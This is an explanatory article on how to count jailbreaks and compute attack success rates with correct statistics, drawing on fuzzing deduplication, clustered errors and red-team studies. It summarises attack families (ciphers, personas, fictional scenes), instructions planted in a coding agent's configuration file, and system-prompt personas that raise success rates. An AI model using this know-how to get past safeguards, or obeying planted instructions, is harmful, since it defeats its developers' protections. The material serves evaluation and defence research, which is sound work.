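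Jailbreaks mostly stay out of the CVE catalogue. OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority, excludes them from its CVE policy and directs people to report them elsewhere. It also generally reserves no identifiers for problems on its own servers. Rule 4.2.3 forbids authorities to base a decision solely on a product's use of AI, but OpenAI's exclusion depends on the kind of problem, since its policy covers technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, record a working group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The catalogue therefore can't show how many jailbreaks a model has, though its rules are a useful guide to counting them.

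### What happened when programmers counted crashes

Software researchers have tested how inaccurate a count can be when it relies on surface differences. Their evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and records those that crash it. Like successful jailbreak variants, crashing inputs show that something is wrong, but many of them can result from the same mistake in the program.

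Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, counted the bugs behind a set of crashes by checking which later fix stopped each one. They fuzzed an old version of a small program called cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. The fuzzing tools had labelled all of these "unique" because each crash took a somewhat different path through the code. The researchers then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

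A coarser method labels each crash by the last few functions running when it happened. It produced 595 labels for the nine bugs, which is much better but still 66 times too many. It also grouped different bugs together. About 16 percent of the labels appeared with more than one bug, so anyone who kept one crash per label could have thrown away real discoveries. One bug had only two crashing inputs, compared with more than 31,000 for the most common bug, and the labels of both inputs also matched other crashes.

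The inflated counts also exaggerated the difference between tools. One fuzzer found significantly more "unique" crashes than its rival, but the difference in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant. Attack counts could exaggerate the difference between two red teams in the same way if one produced hundreds of rewordings of the same attack and the other produced a few unrelated attacks.

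*Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) explains how both errors arise. In one real case, a bug left a program with an invalid memory address, and the input determined where the program next used that address and crashed. In another example, two separate bugs caused crashes inside the same standard copying function. Jiang's team reduced each crashing input to the behaviour needed to trigger the crash, then grouped the inputs by similarity. This produced 48 groups for 39 known bugs, while other methods gave counts at least ten times too high.

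A red team could borrow this approach by removing parts of each successful attack until it stops working, then comparing the necessary parts. Two attacks that look different might depend on the same cipher. The comparison could still mislead, because two models, or two parts of one safeguard, can fail on the same cipher for different reasons.

Duplicate reports are still a problem with newer tools. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for flaws in the core of Windows. They tested their method of removing duplicates on 48 reports of ten flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Seven of the flaws produced more than one crash signature, so grouping by signature gave 20 groups instead of ten. A language model that compared the explanations of the flaws recognised all 48 reports correctly. It treated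 two reports as duplicates only if one minimal fix would block both.

That test contained no separate flaws with similar crashes, so it couldn't show whether the language model merges distinct flaws too readily. In the larger experiments, human reviewers overturned none of the model's 27 merges in one set and seven of 70 in the other. The model also based its judgments on a hypothetical fix, since nobody applied the fix and reran the attacks.

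Some researchers accept the inflated count for the sake of consistency. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) score AI models in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* by the number of distinct crash signatures the models produce, and acknowledge that one flaw may count several times. They argue that analysing the cause of every crash by hand would be impractical, and they don't want scores to depend on whether a developer's patch was correct and complete. They limit the inflation by crediting at most three signatures per challenge. A jailbreak benchmark could similarly cap the successes it credits to any one family.

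The size of the error in these studies can't be applied to jailbreaks. Nobody knows whether a typical collection of jailbreaks overstates the number of weaknesses by a factor of two or a thousand. But wording and technique are surface features, much like the path to a crash, and there is little reason to expect them to match causes more closely than crash paths do.

### A model has no line of code to fix

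Fix-based counting works in software because a programmer can often point to the mistake in the code. If a program accepts input too long for its memory, a length check will stop every input that exploits the mistake. A trained model has no single faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from many parameters together. The developer changes that behaviour through more training or adds safeguards around the model.

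The number of fixes then depends on the defender's tools, even when the model and the forty attacks stay the same. A developer who can only block specific phrases may need forty fixes, one who trains the model on examples of each family may need ten, and a third with a good output filter needs one.

This objection is largely right, though software is less clear-cut than it implies. Klees and colleagues say that what makes a bug distinct is "subjective". They had to inspect each repair by hand, and they split one large update into five separate fixes. An attack can also stop working without anyone repairing the flaw behind it. Kim and colleagues examined 54 of their more serious Windows findings that no longer worked after later updates. In 48 cases the update had repaired the reported flaw, but in the other six it had blocked the attack at another point along its path.

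Software developers have the advantage that they can ask for the smallest change that removes the mistake. Without some such limit, counting by fix is meaningless, because switching the model off or making it refuse everything would "fix" every jailbreak at once. A reasonable substitute is to count a repair only if the model still answers harmless requests about as well as before.

Repairs to models are also seldom complete. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's improved classifier for Fable 5 blocked a technique reported by Amazon researchers in over 99 percent of cases, and a US government testing body verified this. An attacker who keeps trying may still get through. Whether to count that remaining risk as the old finding or a new one is again a matter of choice. For incomplete software fixes, rule 4.2.8 lets numbering authorities use either the existing identifier or a new one.

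The defender's choice of tools matters even more because the defender often counts the findings. In the CVE Program, the authority with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, and that authority is often the company that made the product. A company can report fewer problems by describing forty repairs as one retraining.

An experiment can partly settle whether that description is fair. The developer retrains the original model on attacks from only five of the ten families, then tests it on the other five. If the unseen attacks also stop working and the model still answers harmless requests, the families probably shared a weakness. If only the attacks used in training stop working, the original retraining made several separate repairs at once, like the update that Klees's team split into five. The developer should repeat the experiment with different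 families held out, because one family may be unusually easy to stop. A different training method might give a different result, so the finding applies to the model and the method together.

Tester B can't run this experiment unless B can retrain the model. B can still report how many variants succeeded, how many families they came from and which base requests they got the model to answer, all of which the developer can check. The developer can then add what each repair was and which attacks it stopped. "Forty attacks from ten families, all stopped by one retraining" is more useful than "forty findings" or "one finding". Some statistical purposes don't require a sharp line between old and new findings, because similar attacks can each count as part of a finding.

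## Statistics for probes that succeed or fail together

Tester B's 60 successes in 200 probes are an ASR of 30 percent. The standard formula for a proportion gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 36 percent. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in 95 of 100 repeated tests. The formula assumes that the probes are independent, but B's came in 20 families of ten rewordings, and one rewording is more likely to succeed if others in its family do. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their methods can treat ten rewordings as equivalent to any number of independent findings from one to ten, so B does not have to choose between the two extremes.

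### How correlation shrinks a sample

Let $p$ be the true success rate. The score of a single probe, 1 or 0, then has variance $p(1-p)$. The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two probes from the same family. In a family of $m$ probes, the variance of the total score includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\,p(1-p)$. If the families are independent of each other and equal in size, the variance of the success rate over all $n$ probes is

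$$\text{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of probes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent probes that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, B's design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 200 probes give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval is $\sqrt{5.5}$, or about 2.3, times as wide as it would be with 200 independent probes.

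| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 24–36% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 21–39% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 15–45% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 26 | 12–48% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10–50% |

At $\rho = 0$, belonging to the same family makes no difference. At $\rho = 1$, all ten rewordings of an attack give the same result, so B would have learned as much by sending one rewording of each attack. The estimate stays at 30 percent in every row because correlation affects only its precision.

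Adding more rewordings of each attack barely raises the effective sample size. With $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 rewordings of each attack, B would send 2,000 probes and raise the effective sample size from 36 to just under 40. The effective sample size can never exceed the number of families divided by $\rho$, which here is 40. If B instead divided the original 200 probes into 100 families of two, it would be 133.

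In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on a mathematics test that generates many versions of each question from a template. A small 2024 model answered sets of 100 questions. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so going from five versions per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2 percent. On a programming test with tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.034. The correlations on the two tests differ so much that B can't simply assume a value for jailbreaks.

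### Estimating the correlation

To estimate $\rho$, B needs the number of successes in each family. Suppose nine of the families had 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 2 successes, six had one each and five had none, which adds up to 60. A standard method, analysis of variance, compares the differences between families with the differences within them. If $G$ is the number of families, $\hat p_g$ the success rate in family $g$ and $\hat p$ the overall rate, the two quantities are

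$$\text{MSB} = \frac{m\sum_g(\hat p_g-\hat p)^2}{G-1}, \qquad \text{MSW} = \frac{m\sum_g \hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{G(m-1)},$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{MSB}-\text{MSW}}{\text{MSB}+(m-1)\,\text{MSW}}.$$

For B's families, MSB is 1.19 and MSW is 0.108, so $\hat\rho$ is 0.50. If all the probes in six families had succeeded and all the probes in the other 14 had failed, MSW would be zero and $\hat\rho$ would be 1. If every family had exactly three successes, the estimate would be slightly negative, and analysts would normally treat it as zero.

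The estimate is uncertain when there are few families. Qiu used small pilot tests to predict how much the spread of scores would grow when ten templates supplied all 100 questions. With six source questions in the pilot, most predictions were between 38 percent too low and 20 percent too high. With 15 or more, most were within roughly 16 percent. The correlation also differs between models on the same test, so a value from last year's model is only a rough guide to this year's.

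The variants in a family can have a high $\rho$ without exploiting the same weakness. Qiu grouped the questions in another mathematics test by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40, even though the questions had no common source. The formula predicted the spread of scores fairly well because some groups were harder than others. Similarly, if B tested each attack on a different base request, a family that got an easy request would succeed often, and B might wrongly credit the attack.

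### From the family results to an interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$. Let $Y_g$ be the number of successes in family $g$, $m_g$ the number of probes in it and $\hat p$ the overall success rate. Miller's formula then simplifies to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \big(Y_g - m_g\,\hat p\big)^2}.$$

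Each term is the squared difference between a family's successes and the number it would have had at the overall rate. For B that number is three, so the family with ten successes adds 49 and each family with none adds 9. The total is 226. If each probe in B counted as its own family, the total would be 42, and the formula would give the ordinary standard error. With 226, it gives a standard error of 7.5 percentage points and again an interval of 15 to 45 percent.

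This method suits a test with many families, including families of different sizes. Miller applied it to Anthropic models of 2024. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On 250 mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That ratio corresponds, by the design-effect formula, to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question, so each translation added some information.

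B could also resample whole families, a method called the cluster bootstrap. B draws 20 families at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. B then recalculates the success rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of results, which for these families would be roughly 16 to 45 percent. Drawing single probes instead of families would ignore the correlation within families and produce the narrow interval again. The bootstrap is convenient for statistics without a simple formula, such as union coverage. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for the cluster bootstrap.

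Both methods tend to understate the uncertainty when there are few families, because a small number seldom shows how much attacks can differ. In Qiu's mathematics test, 95 percent intervals from resampled templates contained the true score 97 percent of the time with 50 templates, 93 percent with 20 and 85 percent with ten. In the programming test, they contained it 53 percent of the time with two projects and never with one, since resampling a single project always gives the same result. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, and adds that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate may have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. For B, which has 20 families, the usual small-sample corrections would widen the interval slightly, to 14–46 percent.

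If B had only five families, it would be better to take $\rho$ from an earlier, more varied test of a similar model and multiply the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. In Qiu's tests, intervals widened this way contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time. For best-of-16 rates, they contained it only 76 to 85 percent of the time when the questions came from 10 or 20 templates. A tester who reports a best-of-K rate therefore shouldn't rely on a correction designed for a one-shot rate.

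### Modelling the families directly

The beta-binomial model treats each family as having its own success probability. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, write it as

$$\theta_g \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad Y_g \sim \text{Binomial}(m, \theta_g).$$

Here $\theta$ is the average success rate over all families, $\theta_g$ is the rate for family $g$, and $Y_g$ is the number of successes in that family. The parameter $d$ controls how much the success rates differ between families, and the correlation is $\rho = 1/(d+1)$. B's correlation of 0.5 corresponds to $d = 1$.

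The beta-binomial model fits B's results much better than a model that treats all 200 probes as independent. If every probe independently had a 30 percent chance of success, only about one family in 35 would have no successes, and a family with ten out of ten would almost never occur. Under the beta-binomial model with $\rho = 0.5$, about eight of the 20 families would have no successes and one would have ten. In B's results, five families had no successes and one had ten.

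Bowyer and colleagues get an interval by drawing many random pairs of values for $\theta$ and $d$ from broad prior distributions. They weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, then take the middle 95 percent of the weighted values of $\theta$. In their simulations of small tests, this method gave accurate intervals, while clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. However, the simulations favoured this method because they generated the data from the model it assumes.

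With few families, the starting assumptions also strongly affect the result. Bowyer and colleagues use a distribution for $d$ that implies only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that $\rho$ is below 0.1, but the typical value in Qiu's programming test was well below 0.1. A tester with five families should therefore try several starting assumptions and report how much the interval changes.

The beta-binomial model is particularly useful when successes are rare, where the effective sample size can mislead. Kaur points out that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a formula for independent trials is only an approximation. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of prompts and is tested on 52 families of ten prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in all 520 is 0.5 percent. If $\rho$ is 0.1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 274, and the formula for independent trials gives 6.4 percent, while the beta-binomial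 model gives 2.6 percent. Clustering makes a test with no failures weaker evidence of safety, but in this case using the effective sample size overstates the effect.

So far, each probe has belonged to only one group. Suppose instead that B used the same ten base requests with every attack, so that each rewording in a family carried a different request. An easy request would then produce successes across many families, and two probes could be correlated through either the attack or the request. A mixed-effects logistic regression has a separate term for each:

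$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \beta_0 + u_r + v_a, \qquad u_r \sim N(0,\sigma_u^2), \quad v_a \sim N(0,\sigma_v^2).$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, $\beta_0$ is its value for a typical request and attack, $u_r$ measures how much easier or harder request $r$ is, and $v_a$ measures how much stronger or weaker attack $a$ is. If B sends each variant several times, the statistical model needs another term for the variant. This kind of model suits tests in which attacks and requests cross in this way. It can include features such as the target model or the temperature, so researchers have used one to study attack suffixes that carry over between models.

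A report should say whether it gives the success rate of a typical attack or the average over all attacks, because the two can differ. Suppose a typical attack on a typical request succeeds 30 percent of the time and $\sigma_v$ is 2. An attack one standard deviation stronger would succeed 76 percent of the time, and one that much weaker about 5 percent. The average over all attacks on that request would be about 37 percent, because the stronger attacks raise the average more than the weaker ones lower it.

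The estimate of $\sigma_v$ is very uncertain when there are few families. Even if a tester knew the exact log odds for each of four families, the true $\sigma_v$ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With 20 families, the range would be 0.8 to 1.5 times. Software may also estimate $\sigma_v$ as exactly zero when there are few families, and the regression then treats the rewordings as if they shared only their requests.

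All these methods can also compare two models. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Suppose each model's success rate has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be about 10.7 points if the models faced unrelated attacks, but 4.8 points if they faced the same attacks and their rates had a correlation of 0.8. A 12-point difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only with the shared attacks.

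### New wordings or new attacks

The right interval depends on what B wants to predict. If B plans only to write more rewordings of the same 20 attacks, differences between the attacks add no uncertainty, because all 20 will be in the next test too. The interval then needs to reflect only the variation within families. The table uses B's family results from above and assumes a large supply of possible rewordings.

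| What B wants to predict | What could change the result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New rewordings of the same 20 attacks | Wording | 25–35% |
| All the attacks in a catalogue of 25, from which B drew 20 at random | Wording and the five untested attacks | 22–38% |
| New attacks from a large collection, from which B drew 20 at random | Wording and attack | 15–45% |

The ordinary interval of 24 to 36 percent fits none of these claims. It is slightly too wide for new rewordings and much too narrow for new attacks. The catalogue row includes a finite-population correction, which reduces the uncertainty when a test covers much of the collection it describes. Qiu found that omitting the correction made predictions of the spread wrong by 13 to 35 percent.

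According to Didenko and colleagues, Alberto Abadie and co-authors showed that the choice of clusters should depend on how the researchers drew their sample, not only on whether results are correlated. If B drew attacks at random and then reworded them, each attack and its rewordings form a cluster. If B also wants to predict results for new base requests, the requests need their own term in the model. Clusters sometimes need to be larger because items share a source. The 250 templates in Qiu's mathematics test came from 100 original questions, so two templates could share a question. Similarly, if B adapted several families from one published template, B should consider treating them as one cluster.

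These intervals apply only to attacks like those in the collection that B sampled. Real red teams usually choose attacks they know or expect to work, rather than drawing them at random. When they do, B's interval of 15 to 45 percent describes other attacks that the same person might have chosen in the same way.

### A hundred linked probes as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, the tester reads each response before deciding what to send next. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run only one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. Each one depends on what the expert learned from earlier ones. Repeating the trial requires starting over with a different tester or random seed and no information from the earlier attempt.

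The success rate within a campaign mostly reflects when the expert decides to stop. If an expert fails on 99 probes, succeeds on the hundredth and stops, the rate is 1 percent. If the expert instead sends 50 more probes with the successful technique and all of them work, the rate rises to 34 percent. The model and the discovery are the same in both cases, and each case is one successful campaign.

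A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's example, a red team succeeds against 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to lower the odds as much, if risky models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. But it would be absurd to treat the campaign's hundred probes as a hundred campaigns and divide the odds by nine a hundred times.

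A real red team would have to measure its own rates. Kaur suggests running the campaign against a reference model known to be vulnerable. If the campaign often fails there too, its failure against a new model is weak evidence that the new model is acceptable. Measuring how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models is harder, because someone first has to establish that they are acceptable.

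Even when a campaign counts as one trial, the number of probes before its first success is a useful measure of effort. Each campaign provides one such measurement, so ten campaigns provide ten, which a tester can average or compare between models. The same rule applies to automated attacks that rewrite a request after each refusal. An attack that makes up to 25 attempts on each of 50 requests counts as 50 campaigns, not 1,250 trials, and only if it starts afresh with each request.

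Campaigns can also form clusters. Ten campaigns by the same expert share that person's skills and blind spots, so they are weaker evidence about red teamers in general than ten campaigns by different people. Attacks that do not adapt can cluster in the same way. Timm and colleagues report that one experienced red teamer designed all 500 expert variants in FAR.AI's test. Testing many variants can give a precise success rate for that person's designs, but it can't show how much the rate would change with another expert.

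### Four of 328 prompts

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 to illustrate the problem of units. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and found four cases where its response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four of 328 is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent if the prompts are independent. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses.

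The 328 prompts are the right denominator for the share of prompts that led to a harmful response in this test, and the 1,640 responses are the right one for the share of responses that are harmful. The second rate matters more to a user who receives one response at a time. Dividing four by 1,640 to get 0.24 percent would be a mistake, because four is the number of prompts that led to a harmful response, not the number of harmful responses.

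Kaur notes that the model card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts could have produced between four harmful responses (one each) and 20 (all five each), or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of all responses. The model card says that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, so the harm from that prompt was not an isolated accident, but it did not occur every time.

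Miller averages the scores for each prompt first, then calculates the standard error from the 328 averages. This gives the rate per response without treating the 1,640 responses as independent trials. The standard error also reflects the precision gained from extra responses. In Miller's example, where the probability of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second response to each question reduces the variance by a third. Unlimited responses would reduce it by only two thirds, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

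Some researchers already follow this rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the prompt as the unit of analysis, even where the study sampled 50 responses to each of eight questions. The practice is far from universal in safety reports. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents gave enough information to calculate how strongly the results were correlated.

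### FAR.AI's count of similar variants

Families are a crude way to describe attacks that combine several techniques, because a variant that uses a persona, a fictional scene and a cipher has something in common with variants that use any one of them. Timm and colleagues therefore measure the similarity of each pair of variants. They list the ingredients of each variant, leave out any that every variant in the pool contains, and divide the number of ingredients the two variants share by the number that appear in either. For example, a variant with a persona, a fictional scene and a cipher and one with a persona, a fictional scene and a claim of authority share two of four ingredients, so their similarity is 0.5.

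The similarities form a table, or matrix, $R$, with a 1 wherever a variant meets itself. Each variant $v$ also has a weight $w_v$, the estimated probability that it would pass both a quick screening and a larger test for universal jailbreaks. Variants with no chance of passing get a weight of zero. The effective number of successful variants is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top} R\, \mathbf{w}}.$$

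The denominator is the sum, over every pair of variants (including each variant paired with itself), of the product of their weights and their similarity. For ten variants with equal weights and a similarity of 0.8 between different variants, it is $10 + 90 \times 0.8 = 82$. The numerator is 100, so the ten variants count as about 1.2. With a similarity of 0.2, they count as about 3.6. They would count as ten if they had nothing in common and as one if they were identical.

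When all variants have equal weight and every pair is equally similar, this formula gives the effective sample size from earlier, with similarity in place of $\rho$. Similarity comes from the variants' recipes rather than their results, so the formula is easy to use before a test or after a small one. However, it is only as reliable as the assumption that variants with shared ingredients provide shared evidence.

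The assumption is plausible for near-copies, but it weights every ingredient equally. Suppose two variants share a cipher that makes both work, and each also has four useless ingredients that the other lacks. They share one of nine ingredients, so their similarity is only 0.11, though they succeed for the same reason. Two other variants might share several useless ingredients and succeed for different reasons. Timm and colleagues found large differences between ingredients. Some raised success rates across models and domains, while others helped only in some cases. A similarity based only on the recipe is the same for every model, even when different ingredients matter for different models.

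Attacks with no common ingredients can also exploit the same weakness. A single output filter stopped both the fictional scene and the false claim of authority, but their similarity would be zero, so they would count as two separate attacks. Two unrelated attacks that succeed only because of the same judging error would also count as two.

Leaving out ingredients common to the whole pool can produce odd results. Suppose ten successful variants all use the same cipher, and each adds a different ingredient. If they are the only variants in the pool, the cipher is left out, their similarity is zero, and the effective number is ten. If the pool also includes one failed variant without the cipher, the cipher is counted again. Each pair of successful variants then shares one of three ingredients, and the effective number drops to 2.5, even though the failed variant has a weight of zero. FAR.AI's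 pool used 23 different core strategies, so this problem probably didn't affect its results, but it could easily arise in a smaller test.

Timm and colleagues multiply the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by a redundancy factor, which is the effective number of variants before adjusting for similarity divided by the number after. For the ten variants with similarity 0.8, the factor is $10/1.22$, or 8.2. But if ten of 1,000 variants work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success takes about 91 tries on average, whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. The adjustment makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with other tools, who may find nothing if all ten variants depend on one idea that their tools lack.

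Test results can show whether the similarities are realistic. For each pair of variants, a tester can measure how often both succeed on the same request, after allowing for each variant's overall strength and each request's difficulty. If shared ingredients are a good measure of shared evidence, pairs with more ingredients in common should have more strongly correlated results. FAR.AI's first round ran 1,500 variants on 40 requests for each model, which gives more than a million pairs. The correlation for any one pair would be imprecise, but averages over thousands of pairs with the same similarity would be informative. This requires that enough variants sometimes succeed, because there are no correlations to compare for a model that refuses everything.

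## Attacks under rewording and changed settings

Tester B's ten rewordings of each attack provide less information than ten unrelated probes, but B can use them to test whether an attack depends on its exact words. An attack's paraphrase robustness is the share of rewordings that still succeed when the technique, base request and settings stay the same. To measure it, a tester rewords a working variant, checks that each new version still asks for the same thing, and sends each one several times.

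A model's robustness to paraphrase is a different property, namely whether it makes the same decision on requests that mean the same thing, with or without an attack. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measured it with 2,000 harmless requests that look risky and five paraphrases of each. Mistral 7B, from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, from 2025, both refused about 4.7 percent of the prompts. By the researchers' score, 41 percent of Mistral's refusals seriously contradicted its answers to close paraphrases, compared with 0.4 percent of Qwen's. The score relies partly on each model's own word representations, which may explain some of the gap.

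### What survival and failure suggest

If most rewordings succeed, the weakness probably lies in the idea behind the attack, and blocking the original phrases won't remove it. *GitInject* (2026) tested instructions planted where an AI coding agent would read them. The testers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two malicious instructions, then planted each paraphrase in the agent's configuration file and in the description of a proposed code change. All 20 succeeded in the configuration file and failed in the description, as the originals had. For this agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, success depended on the text's location rather than its wording. Each paraphrase ran only once in each place, and the 20 came from only two instructions.

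How well an attack survives rewording also depends on the model, so a measure of its robustness to paraphrasing applies to a particular model. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a sentence planted to influence an AI agent that makes purchases. In 90 scenarios using 16 framings of the sentence, a model from Google's Flash-Lite line acted on it 73 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, did so 30 percent of the time.

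Failure is harder to interpret. If the original still works and the rewordings don't, the attack probably depends on a narrow trigger. If the original has stopped working but rewordings succeed, the developer has probably patched only the known wording. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter that searches for phrases common in jailbreaks. It blocked four of 20 known jailbreak templates but only five of 100 paraphrases. Maiorano had told the paraphrasing model to avoid the original trigger words, so a drop was likely. The reported p-value of 0.04 was also calculated as if the five paraphrases of each template were independent, so it overstates the evidence.

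Rewording can also weaken the attack itself. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test with 1,440 jailbreaks written for ChatGLM3-6B, a 2023 model. The testers replaced words with synonyms to make the jailbreaks look less like the known attacks in a stored collection. With these changes, 232 jailbreaks got past the comparison with known attacks, but only 1.4 percent of the 1,440 got through the other defences and produced a harmful response, compared with 4.9 percent of the originals. The researchers suggest that the substitutions removed some of what made the attacks work.

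### An attacker needs only one wording

An attacker who has a working input can copy it exactly, so one objection is that it doesn't matter whether paraphrases fail. Early jailbreak research supports this objection. In 2023 the strongest automated attacks added a string of odd characters to the request. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing 10 percent of those characters could cut the success rate below 1 percent, but an attacker had no reason to change them.

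A 2023 defence called SmoothLLM sends the model several randomly altered copies of each input and follows the majority of the responses. Semantic smoothing, introduced in 2024, uses paraphrases instead of random changes. Both defences relied on attacks failing when their wording changed, but many current attacks still work after such changes. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested both defences on six open models, most of them from 2025 or 2026, using 100 attacks written in fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. These attacks depend on the meaning of the text, which the paraphrases preserved. The average success rate was 13.3 percent with no defence, 15.2 percent with SmoothLLM and 16.0 percent with semantic smoothing. The increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either defence protected the models.

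The objection is right about harm, because a fragile attack can do full damage until somebody blocks it. But paraphrase robustness affects how hard the attack is to stop. A developer can stop a fragile attack by blocking its wording, while a robust one will still work when reworded. Robustness also affects how easily an attacker who lacks the original could find a version that works. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates had the lowest success rate of the four attack families on both models. An automated search that kept revising its inputs had the highest, succeeding in 8.5 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent on Fable 5. The families differ in more than wording, but the result suggests that an attacker may have to search for the one wording that works.

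### Rewording the instructions around an attack

An attack's success can also depend on text that the attacker didn't write. Many products give the model a system prompt, with standing instructions about its role or tone. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack the same and changed only the system prompt. They tested three attacks on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, using 50 base requests. The system prompts gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness, and didn't mention safety. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2 percent of requests in the model's default state and 58 percent with the conscientious persona. On the same model, that persona raised the success rate of one of the other two attacks by four points and didn't change the other's.

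The researchers then tested whether the exact wording of a trait's description mattered. For one attack on Llama 2 13B, they had another model write ten paraphrases of each description and kept only those with very similar meanings. The success rate in the default state was 14 percent.

| Trait | Original description | Mean of ten paraphrases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 4.5 |
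| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 6.8 |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 7.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 7.4 |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 6.8 |

The traits stayed in the same order, and differences between traits accounted for about 74 percent of the variance among the 50 paraphrases. Park and colleagues conclude that a trait's meaning has a consistent effect when the model and attack stay the same. This is convincing for the order, although neuroticism and extraversion are too close to separate. The success rates were much less stable, with every paraphrase mean 6 to 17 points higher than the figure for the original description. The agreeable persona appeared to make the model safer than its default state with the original wording, but slightly less safe with the paraphrases.

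### Best, mean and union success

Maple and colleagues propose a measure of how much an attack's success depends on its settings. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) compares the best variant's success rate with the average over all the variants tested:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

The measure is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The researchers applied it to an attack that encodes requests in a cipher. They varied how many letters the cipher changed and how many examples of it they gave the model first, for a total of 36 settings. They collected one response to each of 100 base requests at every setting. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the union coverage expected if success at one setting were independent of success at the others.

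| Model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% | almost 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% | 64% |

The best setting on Mistral-7B succeeded about five times as often as the average setting, so a paper that reported only the 81 percent would give a poor idea of typical performance. But the average depends on which settings the testers chose. On Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Without them, the mean would be 8.1 percent and the VSM 0.52, although the best variant would be just as effective. A VSM is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of settings, which Maple and colleagues also want papers to include.

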